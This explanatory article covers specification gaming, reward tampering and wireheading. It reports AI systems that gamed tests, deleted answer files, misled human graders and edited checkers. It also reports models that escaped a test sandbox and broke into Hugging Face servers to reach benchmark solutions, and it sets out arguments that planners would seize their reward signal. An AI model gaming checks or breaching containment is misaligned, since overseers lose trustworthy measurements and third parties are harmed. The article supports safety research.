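# Specification gaming and trivially satisfied objectives in AI

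## What does it mean for an AI to satisfy its objective trivially?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system satisfies its objective trivially when it earns the best possible score while doing none of the work that its designers wanted the score to measure. This can happen because designers can seldom express what they want in a form a machine can use, so they specify something computable instead, such as a count of errors, the points in a game or the number of software tests that pass. A high score usually accompanies good work, but sometimes a coding system deletes the test it was failing. Engineers have been collecting examples of such behaviour in real systems for years. Theorists have worried about a more drastic version, in which a capable machine fakes its own success or changes its goal to one that is always satisfied.

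### Objectives, rewards and utility functions

Training a machine-learning system means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve the value of a formula called the objective function, or objective. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes three things that tend to be confused under that name. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug from one place to another in reasonable time without breaking anything. The design specification is the formula the designer writes, perhaps one that favours keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does. The written formula is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, and many proxies work well enough. For example, "misclassify as few of these labelled images as possible"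 has been a good proxy for recognising images in general.

In reinforcement learning, the objective takes the form of a reward, a number the system receives after it acts. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, divides the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which responds to each action with a new situation and a reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training changes the policy so that behaviour that earned reward becomes more likely. The aim is to maximise total reward over the long run, so giving up some reward now can be worthwhile if it leads to more later. From step t of a game ending at step T, this total is R(t+1) + R(t+2) + … + R(T). For chess, the natural scheme is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw or any unfinished position.

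Developers train language models in much the same way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) identifies three sources of reward: a model of human preferences, another AI acting as judge, and an automatic verifier such as a unit test. Each reduces a complicated goal to a single number, so behaviours that differ in ways people care about, such as giving a valid proof and fabricating one, can get the same score.

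The concept of a utility function comes from economics and decision theory. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, describes it as a function that assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. A planning agent predicts where its possible actions lead, scores those futures with its utility function, and takes the action with the highest expected score. The utility function can simply return the latest reward, and *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) treats reinforcement learning as that special case. It can also depend on things in the world, such as chess games that were actually played. An agent receives reward from outside but chooses actions using a utility function within itself, and a trained network need not contain such a function.

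### From gaming to a trivial optimum

The standard definition of specification gaming, from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues' *Specification gaming* (2020), is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". For example, a student who copies a classmate's homework gets the marks without learning the material. People who work on language models more often call it reward hacking. That term is used so loosely that *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against combining everything it covers into a single rate.

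A system games its specification when it picks behaviour that scores high but has little value to its designers. Gaming comes in degrees, and a trivial optimum is the extreme case, in which the system gets the maximum score without doing any of the intended work and produces no more value than if it had never been switched on. An objective with such an optimum is degenerate. In the strictest case, every outcome gets the same score, so doing nothing scores as well as any other behaviour.

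Most specification gaming is far from trivially satisfying the objective. For example, a chatbot that pads its answers because its raters like length is exploiting its reward, but it is still answering questions.

### One chess player, three routes

A program designed to win at chess can disappoint its designers in at least three ways, which differ in what the program alters.

An AI can exploit a loosely written rule. If designers reward a chess program for captures because they expect captures to lead to wins, Sutton and Barto warn that it might take its opponent's pieces even at the cost of the game. The scoring works as written and the agent hasn't changed, but its task is now capturing pieces instead of winning. This is gaming, though hardly trivial, since capturing a decent opponent's pieces still takes some skill at chess. The objective becomes trivial under a worse rule that counts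 an opponent's failure to reply as a win, because the agent then only needs to crash the opponent's software. Rudner and Toner mention a tic-tac-toe program that evolved to do this. A better rule would prevent it, at least in principle. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for learning rewards from people, leaves open whether anyone can manage this in practice.

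An AI can satisfy its objective trivially even when the reward rule is correct, such as one point per win and nothing else, because the score still has to be stored somewhere. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with a register that holds the number of games it has won. If the robot's goal is to make that number as large as possible, a short subroutine that increments the register works better than playing chess. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a board-game agent that interferes with the sensor that counts its score. This is reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward by interfering with the machinery that computes, transmits or observes it.

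The textbook picture assumes that reward is computed outside the agent and that the agent cannot change this computation at will, which rules out tampering. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the assumption fails for an agent acting in the real world, where the reward function is a file on a computer or a preference in someone's head. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish changing the program that computes the reward from corrupting the information that reaches it. The chess agent could edit the code that recognises checkmate, or show its camera a photograph of a won position.

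Ordinary AI systems can satisfy an objective trivially. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, includes a puzzle task in which the model replaces the checking function with one that always passes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a report by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, of reasoning models gaming a chess task.

The last way to satisfy an objective trivially is goal rewriting, in which an agent replaces its own utility function. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a thought experiment about a planner rather than a trained system. A generally intelligent program plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves such as "Knight F3" and gets back the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility function is initially that reward, but a bug makes the interface accept a command that replaces the function with "return 1". Once the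 agent sends it, the rules of chess are the same, but every future scores 1, even if the agent loses every game. Its new objective is degenerate in the strictest sense. In their telling, all that remains for the agent is to make sure that nobody restores the old function.

Reward tampering and goal rewriting are easy to confuse because both end with a maximum score. But an agent that tampers with its reward still pursues its original goal, which is reward, whereas an agent that rewrites its goal abandons the original. An argument that a planner would refuse to rewrite its goal therefore does not by itself show that a planner whose goal is reward would not tamper with the mechanism that produces its reward.

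Papers differ on how to group reward tampering and specification gaming. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), a study of language models that learn from feedback within a conversation, counts reward tampering as an advanced form of specification gaming. The 2021 paper on reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues excludes gaming of the reward function from its scope. The grouping matters little as long as it is clear what the system altered, because the remedy depends on that. A more careful rule does not stop an agent from overwriting a counter. Protecting the counter can, but that does not help if it counts the wrong thing.

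### Where "wireheading" comes from

Discussions of tampering and goal rewriting often use the word "wireheading", which goes back to experiments on rats. James Olds was using a hand-held button to send quarter-second trains of current through an electrode in a rat's brain when he noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last shock (National Academy of Sciences, *Biographical Memoirs*, 1999). Olds and Milner (1954) later formally reported, in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, that rats would work for the current alone.

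*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviews experiments in which a rat could step on a pedal to deliver a brief shock to its own brain. With the current off, rats pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or fewer after that. With the current on and the electrode in a rewarding place, the rate rose to 200 an hour or more, and to 7,000 at the best sites. One animal pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Popular accounts are more extreme than Olds's review, which describes exhaustion and sleep. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site, some of the rats pressed until they died of hunger or thirst.

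A less famous result in the same review complicates the picture of the helpless addict, because whether a rat became sated depended on where its electrode was. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus showed no sign of having had enough. But one rat with an electrode further forward, which pressed the pedal about 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session, pressed it only 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours.

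In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) considers the analogy with the rat precise for a reward-driven agent that has a delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets the agent choose what its own sensors report. Like the rat, the agent acts and its reward goes up. He regards the word "wireheading" as an extrapolation when applied to agents with no reward signal. Retellings tend to skip another difference between the rat and a machine. The experimenters implanted the wire, so the rat only had to find the pedal. A machine would also have to find its equivalent of the wire, unless its designers had carelessly provided one.

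Authors have since used "wireheading" in several senses. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) limits it to manipulation of the measurement and treats it as a subset of reward hacking. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) likewise limits it to subverted evidence or reward. It leaves self-modification to a companion paper, the one with the "return 1" example, which still lists "wireheading" as a keyword. Roman Yampolskiy uses the word for any loss of integrity in a reward or utility function, which covers both subverted rewards and self-modification. The broadest usage is on GreaterWrong, a mirror of rationalist forums, where it means anything that produces "counterfeit utility", in humans as well as AIs. The question of whether AIs will wirehead can therefore be about either the reward or the goal,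 and should specify which.

### Having a trivial optimum and moving to it

Whether an objective has a trivial optimum depends on the objective and the setting in which a system pursues it. We can show that one exists without running any system, by identifying an action that earns the top score without doing any work. A given system may or may not take that action, depending on what it can discover and how it chooses. People who argue about wireheading often confuse whether such an action exists with whether a system would take it.

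Africa and Ting trained two small language models under a scheme in which the model's own grade for its answer became its reward. A model can trivially maximize this reward by writing anything and giving itself full marks. This strategy is provably optimal because, if honest work can earn at most r, with r below 1, full marks beat any honest step by at least 1 − r. On one-sentence news summaries, Llama-3.1-8B came close to this optimum, with reward near 0.95 and accuracy near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for both when an outside measure set the reward. Mistral-7B, doing single-digit arithmetic, also inflated its grades but kept an accuracy of 0.75. The proof can't be used to predict which of these will happen, because a model that gives itself full marks gets the same reward whether or not it does the work.

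Krakovna and colleagues note that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. But an agent able to find a loophole may have no reason to use it. If Omohundro's chess robot has a utility function about games won in the world, it may understand its win register perfectly and gain nothing by incrementing it. Brian Tomasik (2014), a writer on the ethics of suffering, argues that the main question is whether the agent judges a change to itself by the values it holds before the change or by those it would hold afterwards. He calls his argument speculative, and Yampolskiy concluded that wireheading in sufficiently capable self-improving machines was still an unsolved problem, although many others were optimistic.

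Optimists rely mainly on three claims. The first is that planners protect their goals. The chess robot in Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), for example, resists even having checkers added to its utility function, because it would then play less chess. The second is that trained networks may not aim at reward at all, since training uses reward to strengthen whatever behaviour came before it, and that behaviour may serve quite different goals. The third is that developers discard useless systems. They would probably reject a chess program that had stopped playing chess at its first demonstration, and Rudner and Toner observe that the simplest specification failures usually become obvious well before deployment.

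## What trivial solutions have AI systems found?

Engineers have caught AI systems exploiting their objectives since at least the early 1980s, but for decades they mostly shared these stories by word of mouth. Two collections published in spring 2018 documented many of them.

The better known is a public spreadsheet, which Krakovna (2018) announced on 2 April 2018 in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. It started with about 30 cases merged from older lists and had a form for submitting more. An entry has to fit the definition of specification gaming and clearly be a hack, not just a poor solution. Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60 in April 2020. A later copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. A few don't fit the criteria well. In one, computer-controlled characters in the video game Elite Dangerous got extremely powerful weapons, but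 the cause was apparently a networking fault that had little to do with any objective.

The other collection is about evolutionary algorithms. These make copies of programs or simulated creatures with random changes, score each copy with a formula called a fitness function, and breed mostly from the high scorers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 first-hand anecdotes from researchers, selected from 90 submissions. Only two of its four categories, badly chosen fitness functions and exploited bugs, concern gaming. The other two cover legitimate solutions that exceeded the researchers' expectations, and resemblances to biology. The two collections overlap, since 14 of the spreadsheet's 62 entries credit Lehman and colleagues.

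### Tests that an empty program can pass

Some of the clearest examples come from GenProg, which repairs software automatically. It takes a faulty program and a set of tests, then evolves changes to the code, favouring versions that pass more tests. In *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators, compared automated repair to a whiny child who gets into the bathtub as told but doesn't wash.

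When MIT Lincoln Laboratory used GenProg to repair a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. An empty list has no items in the wrong order, so the program passed every test without sorting anything.

A similar gap in the tests led GenProg to remove a feature from a small web server. The server had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. The researchers gave GenProg five tests of ordinary behaviour, such as fetching a page, but none of them needed POST to work, so GenProg closed the hole by removing POST. The repair was bad but not trivial, because the rest of the server still worked. When the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

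Weimer suggested asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass a given test. Tests often check that a program doesn't do something bad, and a program that does nothing will usually pass them. For example, a test that fails a program only for printing a certain error message will pass a program that prints nothing. In another GenProg project, the fitness function capped the processor time a program could use, to stop runaway computation. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time.

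Doing nothing can also score better than any alternative. In 2013 Tom Murphy wrote PlayFun, a program that plays Nintendo games without knowing their rules. It analyses a short recording of human play, picks out values in the game's memory that tend to rise, and searches for button presses that make them rise further. This worked well on Super Mario Bros. and terribly on Tetris. Placing a piece earns a few points, so PlayFun piled pieces up haphazardly and never completed a line. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists this as pausing "to avoid losing". The pause put off the loss indefinitely, though it left PlayFun far short of a maximum score.

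### Rewards for steps along the way

Designers often add rewards for partial progress, because a system rewarded only for finishing a long task may never finish it by chance. But the system can then keep collecting the partial rewards without finishing the task.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the most famous case, an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The developers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

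According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a simulated bicycle from 1998 learned to ride in circles around a goal because its designers rewarded it for getting closer but didn't penalise it for moving away. Suppose each metre closer earns one point. Riding straight to a goal 100 metres away earns 100 points in total, but a loop that takes the bicycle ten metres closer and then ten metres further away earns ten points a lap for as long as the bicycle keeps riding. If the bicycle lost a point for each metre it moved away, each lap would earn nothing overall. Krakovna and colleagues note that rewards for partial progress can change which strategy is best unless they are potential-based, which roughly means that gains and losses cancel out over any round trip.

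The boat and the bicycle both had to keep steering, and the boat's timing took skill, so neither solution was a trivial optimum. Both went somewhere other than where their designers intended.

### Faults in the game or simulator

Even a sensible objective can fail if the software that simulates the task has a bug. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The fitness function favoured stops that put little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Lehman and colleagues explain that the evolved programs produced forces too large for the computer to store, an error called overflow. The simulator sometimes recorded these forces as zero, so it calculated no stress and the programs received a perfect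 score.

The tic-tac-toe program mentioned earlier came from a class at the University of Texas at Austin, also in 1997. Students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinite board. One entry used a neural network that could choose squares at almost any distance, and it evolved to open with an extremely distant move, which won many matches. The opposing programs tried to expand their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, so the network won by forfeit after hardly playing.

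Researchers at the University of Freiburg evolved an agent to maximise its score in the Atari game Q*bert. The agent found a sequence of moves that finished the first level without starting the second. The platforms began to blink, and its score rose rapidly while it wandered about, apparently aimlessly. It scored nearly a million points, compared with a previous best of around 24,000. Even the game's original developers hadn't known about the bug, though people had been playing Q*bert for decades.

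Sometimes the flawed simulator is itself a neural network. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to survive as long as possible in a scene from the shooting game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs. The agent practised inside a network that had learned to imitate the game. In some runs, it found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from ever shooting, or that made fireballs disappear as they began to form. These tricks exploited the network's errors, so they would not help in the real game. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a more general entry on planners that use a learned model, which tend to choose plans that depend on the model's least accurate predictions. This happens because a planner looks for the highest predicted score, and some of the highest predictions will be errors.

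### Graders within reach

In all these cases, the system exploited the task itself. A few systems have instead misled the grader or interfered with its work.

In one experiment, people watched a simulated robot hand on video, and their judgements of whether it was grasping an object determined its reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe how the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that, from the only view the judges had, it seemed to be holding the object.

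In one GenProg experiment, the test compared each program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, though all were plainly still broken. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a single program that had deleted the files when it ran. With nothing left to compare against, the test gave perfect scores to that program and all the others.

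An older case involves Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. Eurisko gave each of these a worth, up to a maximum of 1,000, and recorded which rule had created what. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that Lenat once noticed a new rule whose worth kept rising. The rule looked for the most valuable new concepts and entered its own name as their creator, without doing anything useful. Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules could change any of its code, including any safeguards he added. He eventually put a small core of the code where the rules couldn't modify it.

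Language models that write and run code can do similar things when the grader is a file they can edit. The model in *RH-Detect* that replaced a puzzle's checking function with one that always passes resembles GenProg's file deleter. In a far more elaborate case from July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit real software vulnerabilities. According to *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of their isolated test environment, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached the benchmark's stored solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal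 the answers. Either way, the models did a great deal of real hacking, which is the skill ExploitGym tests, but they attacked the test environment and Hugging Face instead of the benchmark's intended targets.

### How trivial were the solutions?

The cases differ in whether the system earned the highest possible score, whether it had to keep working to earn it, and whether it interfered with the scoring.

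| Case | Top score? | Continued action? | Interference with scoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting program that returns an empty list | Yes | No | No |
| Program that deletes the answer files | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paused Tetris game | No, but no loss either | No | No |
| Far-away tic-tac-toe move | Yes, a win | No | No |
| Aircraft brake that overflows | Yes | Only during the landing | No |
| CoastRunners boat | No | Yes | No |
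| Q*bert agent | No | Yes | No |
| Doom agent | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Robot hand at the camera | Unclear | Yes, to hold its position | It misled the grader |
| Eurisko's self-crediting rule | Nearly | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI models on ExploitGym | Unclear | Yes | They reached the stored solutions |

Only four of the spreadsheet's 62 entries end in inactivity or empty output: the empty list, the deleted answer files, the paused Tetris game, and a Go program that learned to pass forever when passing was allowed. The first two, both from GenProg, are the only ones that clearly earned the top score.

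Tampering is just as rare, and the only clear examples are the deleted files and Eurisko's rule. The robot hand is borderline, because it changed what the grader saw but not how the grader worked. Another borderline case is a robot that had to stack two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a wall sensor. It found that pressing an object against the sensor in a particular way left the sensor active after contact ended. The Q*bert agent arguably belongs here too, since it made the game's scoring malfunction, but it did so through legal moves and never altered the scoring code. No entry describes an agent that replaced its own goal.

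That leaves five of the 62 entries that are clearly inactive, clearly tampering or both. A few more count as trivial optima, although the system had to do something to reach them. These include the aircraft brake, the tic-tac-toe program and a robot arm that had to push an object onto a marker. A learned classifier judged the arm's success from images, and the arm found a peculiar movement that the classifier scored as certain success while the object stayed off the marker.

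Lucrative loops are more common, with about ten entries. In one, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to vibrate against it as fast as possible. Most of the remaining entries describe strange or illegitimate ways of doing something that still resembles the task. For instance, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would learn to walk or crawl. Instead, they grew tall and fell over, which briefly made them move quickly.

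The record contains many examples of specification gaming but very few of the extreme kind, where a system satisfies its objective and has nothing left to do. This is poor evidence that the extreme kind is rare, because of how people compiled the record.

### Limits of the list as evidence

The spreadsheet lists 62 reported cases of gaming from about four decades, but it doesn't count the training runs in which a system could have gamed its objective and didn't. It therefore can't be used to tell whether gaming is common or rare in such runs. Estimating a rate requires a fixed set of tasks and a record of every attempt, and researchers now collect this data for language models.

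People also choose what to submit, and a burning boat going in circles is a more memorable example than a program that prints nothing. Lehman and colleagues call their own selection a "greatest hits" collection. A researcher whose system learns to do nothing will often treat this as an ordinary bug and fix it without reporting it, which would make trivial solutions look rarer than they are. But researchers who see nothing odd have nothing to submit, so both collections must contain far more failures than a random sample of experiments would.

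A more worrying gap is the gaming that nobody noticed. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions, and its solutions scored very well on a standard geological measure. The experimenters were delighted until an expert looked at the layouts, which were piles of many-sided rocks that no geologist would accept. Without the expert, this might have been recorded as a success. Researchers can also suspect gaming where there is none. Babak Hodjat's team assumed that an evolved solution to a signal-routing problem was cheating because it seemed too small to be correct, but it passed when they tested it on every possible case.

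Short summaries also lose details. The spreadsheet attributes Eurisko's trick to a "game-playing agent", but it came from a single rule inside a program for making discoveries. In another Q*bert exploit, the agent repeatedly lures an enemy off the edge. The spreadsheet says this earns enough points for an extra life, while Lehman and colleagues say the game fails to count the agent's death. Some entries rest on a tweet, a YouTube video or a forum comment. These problems cast little doubt on whether the behaviour happened, but the original report is a better source for exactly why a trick earned its score.

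The collections show that competent people overlook loopholes in many different kinds of task. Any one loophole looks obvious afterwards, but after reading sixty cases it is harder to believe that a more careful designer would have closed them all. The collections are weaker evidence of how difficult loopholes are to close. In the GenProg cases, a better fitness function or a ban on certain behaviour eventually produced properly repaired programs. Other fixes took several rounds. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that outpaced its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test, which always used the same inputs, and stopped copying themselves while it lasted. When Ofria varied the inputs, the organisms evolved to perform only sometimes the tasks that sped up their copying, so many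 passed the test and copied faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates down each family line and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors. In another project, physicists searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon got one with all the atoms at a single point. They fixed their model, got a solution that broke a different physical law, and gave up on the collaboration.

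The list is weakest as evidence about what a capable planner would do. About two in five of its entries come from evolutionary algorithms, which have no foresight and simply try random changes and keep what scores well. Ofria's organisms had no awareness of being tested. The program that deleted GenProg's answer files also gave its competitors perfect scores, which a deliberate strategy would probably have avoided. Most of the reinforcement-learning agents also found their tricks by trial and error, then repeated what earned reward. These cases reveal flaws in the objectives, but they provide little evidence about whether a system that understood its objective would look for such flaws.

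PlayFun comes closer to planning, because it simulated possible futures before choosing which buttons to press, and it paused when the game was about to end. But it looked only seconds ahead and had no concept of Tetris or a grader. The OpenAI models, by contrast, had to escape their test environment, get access to the internet and combine stolen credentials with several vulnerabilities before they reached anything connected with their score. No single step would have earned them a point on the benchmark.

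## Would a planner that maximises its reward signal take control of the signal?

Most of the systems in the early collections found their exploits by trial and error. A planner could instead work out in advance that controlling its reward signal would yield more reward than doing the intended task. Ring and Orseau argued in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) that an ideal planner whose goal is reward would take control of the signal once it was confident enough that it could. They based their agent on AIXI, a mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent, so a lack of intelligence can't explain the result.

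### AIXI, an ideal planner

Marcus Hutter defined AIXI in 2000. Its only goal is to collect as much reward as possible, and at first it knows nothing about its environment except that some computer program could generate it. AIXI considers every such program and initially gives shorter ones more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. After every action, AIXI receives an observation and a reward, and it discards the programs that would have produced anything else.

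To choose an action, AIXI uses the remaining programs to predict what would follow each option, how it would then respond, and so on up to some final step. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Sometimes this means giving up reward early on to learn which program is right.

No computer can run AIXI, but Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note that under some assumptions it does reasonably well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison of AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to change how they think. AIXI's design likewise assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its way of choosing actions.

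AIXI's definition covers only agents that maximise an external reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) aims to remove this restriction. Ring and Orseau had already experimented with other goals. They kept AIXI's method of planning, allowed the agent any initial beliefs about its environment, and compared four utility functions, each of which scores the agent's history of actions and observations.

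### The delusion box

The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's sensors. It is a function d that turns one observation into another, so when the world produces an observation o, the agent receives d(o). At first, d leaves every observation unchanged. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action that affects the world and a small program that defines d. The agent can make its sensors report whatever it chooses by sending a different program.

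*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea to chess. A judge scores each game, but the agent only sees the reward its sensor reports. If it alters the sensor to always report the reward for a win, it gets that reward even when it loses.

Ring and Orseau meant the box to represent any way an agent might change its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. They thought real agents would probably have this kind of control, because an agent acting in the world can usually affect the things closest to it, including its sensors.

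### Four agents and what they do with the box

At each step, the reward-maximising agent receives a reward between 0 and 1, along with other information. It tries to maximise its total reward over a fixed number of future steps. Ring and Orseau claim in their Statement 1 that this agent will use the box, because it can program the box to report a reward of 1 for ever.

How sure must the agent be that the box exists? Call this probability P, and let r be the average reward the agent expects if there is a box and it leaves it alone. Trying to use the box is worth at least P × 1 per step, since the attempt succeeds whenever the box exists. Ring and Orseau make the alternative look as good as possible by supposing that, if there is no box, the agent would earn the full reward of 1 without one. Leaving the box alone is then worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1. The agent will therefore use the box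 once

P > P × r + 1 − P,

which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r).

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.1 without the box, the threshold is about 0.53, so it will act when it is only slightly more than half sure. The threshold rises to 0.67 for an expected reward of 0.5, and to 0.91 for 0.9, because an agent that expects more reward has less to gain by acting and more to lose. At 0.9, the agent can gain at most another 0.1 and risks losing the reward it already gets.

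The agent may switch at a lower P than these thresholds, which are upper limits. Suppose ordinary work earns r whether or not there is a box, and a failed attempt earns nothing. The agent then switches when P exceeds r, which lowers the three thresholds to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If the agent can keep working while it tries, so that a failed attempt loses no reward, any chance that the box exists is enough.

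The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, which can happen only once, and each step of delay halves the value of success. It judges success entirely by its observations. Statement 2 is that this agent will also use the box if the box can display success sooner than the agent could achieve it. If the box needs s steps and actually achieving the goal needs n, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2^(s − n). For example, suppose the goal is to see a board with the opponent in checkmate. The box can show this in one step, whereas winning might take 40, so the threshold is 2^(−39), or about one in 550 billion. The threshold is so low because the agent discounts delayed success so steeply.

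The prediction-seeking agent earns 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. Statement 3 is that it will use the box to make its observations easy to predict, for example by showing itself an endless row of zeros. It must first learn that the box exists, but it can do this before it understands the rest of the world. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight on possible environments, so identifying the true environment takes about ten errors if it starts with a weight of one in a thousand, and about twenty if it starts at one in a million. The environments that contain a box together have more weight than the true one alone, so the agent needs fewer errors to become convinced that it has a box.

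The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some distant time step, so it learns most from observations that it did not expect. According to Statement 4, the best possible version of this agent won't consistently use the box. It would learn nothing more about the world from observations that it had programmed itself, and they would hide observations that it could learn from.

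*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the argument for this exception assumes the box can't produce every observation at random with equal probability. A box that produced pure noise would surprise the agent for ever. Aslanides's thesis *AIXIJS* (2016), which presents browser-based simulations of AIXI-like agents, found a related weakness in two agents that sought unpredictable observations. They became stuck on a source of noise and stopped exploring. A third agent, which sought information about its environment, explored normally.

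Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) objected that seeking knowledge is a very specialised goal, whereas people want agents for many purposes. A knowledge-seeking chess player, for instance, would have no reason to win unless winning taught it something.

The other three agents don't all lose the same amount of information by using the box. The reward-maximising agent only has to overwrite its reward, so it can still observe everything else. Ring and Orseau compare it to a human drug user, except that it keeps its ability to reason and to learn about the world. They argue that it would then devote itself to staying switched on, which is easier if it can still observe its surroundings. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations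 with invented ones, so they can no longer observe the real world.

### A demonstration in a browser

Aslanides also built a demonstration of the reward-maximising case. An agent searches a small maze for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile alters the agent's sensors so that every later observation comes with a reward of about 10^16. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches normally until the sensor-altering tile is within six steps, then goes straight there. Every action then earns the same reward, and the agent never does anything useful again.

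This illustrates the argument but barely tests it, since Aslanides designed the maze to produce this behaviour. The agent headed for the tile before ever stepping on it, so its model of the maze must already have included the tile's effect. The size of the reward also made the decision easy, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of getting 10^16 is worth ten million on average, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent can never get more than 1 per step. But the demonstration shows that an agent can behave like this without AIXI's unlimited computing power, since this one planned only six steps ahead.

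### How secure is the argument?

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with supporting arguments, not theorems with proofs, and Hibbard agrees that the arguments aren't complete proofs. The missing proofs matter little for the reward-maximising agent, because the calculation is short and, as Hibbard notes, doesn't rely on AIXI's particular weighting of programs, though the calculation's assumptions are easier to question.

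One assumption is that the agent has already learned about the box. Ring and Orseau assume in a footnote that it has explored enough to make P as high as necessary, and Hibbard describes how exploration could push P ever closer to 1. But even ideal planners don't always explore. Aslanides gave one agent a strong initial belief that the squares next to it were traps, where it would lose 5 points a step for ever, compared with 1 point a step for waiting. There were no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner for the whole simulation and never found out. An agent that was equally pessimistic about interfering with its sensors might never try it.

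Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, try to explain how an agent would discover that it could control its reward. Cohen describes their main example in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic display shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Two theories explain the agent's past rewards equally well. One is that its reward is the number on the display, and the other is that its reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will then match the paper, which refutes the theory about the display. After that, the best way to get reward is to control what the camera sees.

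The argument so far rests on four assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming theories about where its reward comes from. It must plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognising when information is worth having. It must not start out heavily biased towards the theory its designers would prefer. Finally, it must be able to run the experiment without giving up much reward.

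Cohen thinks the assumption about bias would fail for an agent that only plays chess. The theory that winning earns reward is very simple. The alternative theory is that a computer on Earth simulates the agent's games and someone could interfere with that computer. This is so much more complicated that a rational agent wouldn't spend time on it, and it would be hard to test through chess moves. An agent that already needs to understand computers and cameras to do its job would find the alternative much less far-fetched. The argument therefore applies better to a general-purpose assistant than to a chess program, even if the chess program is much better at its task.

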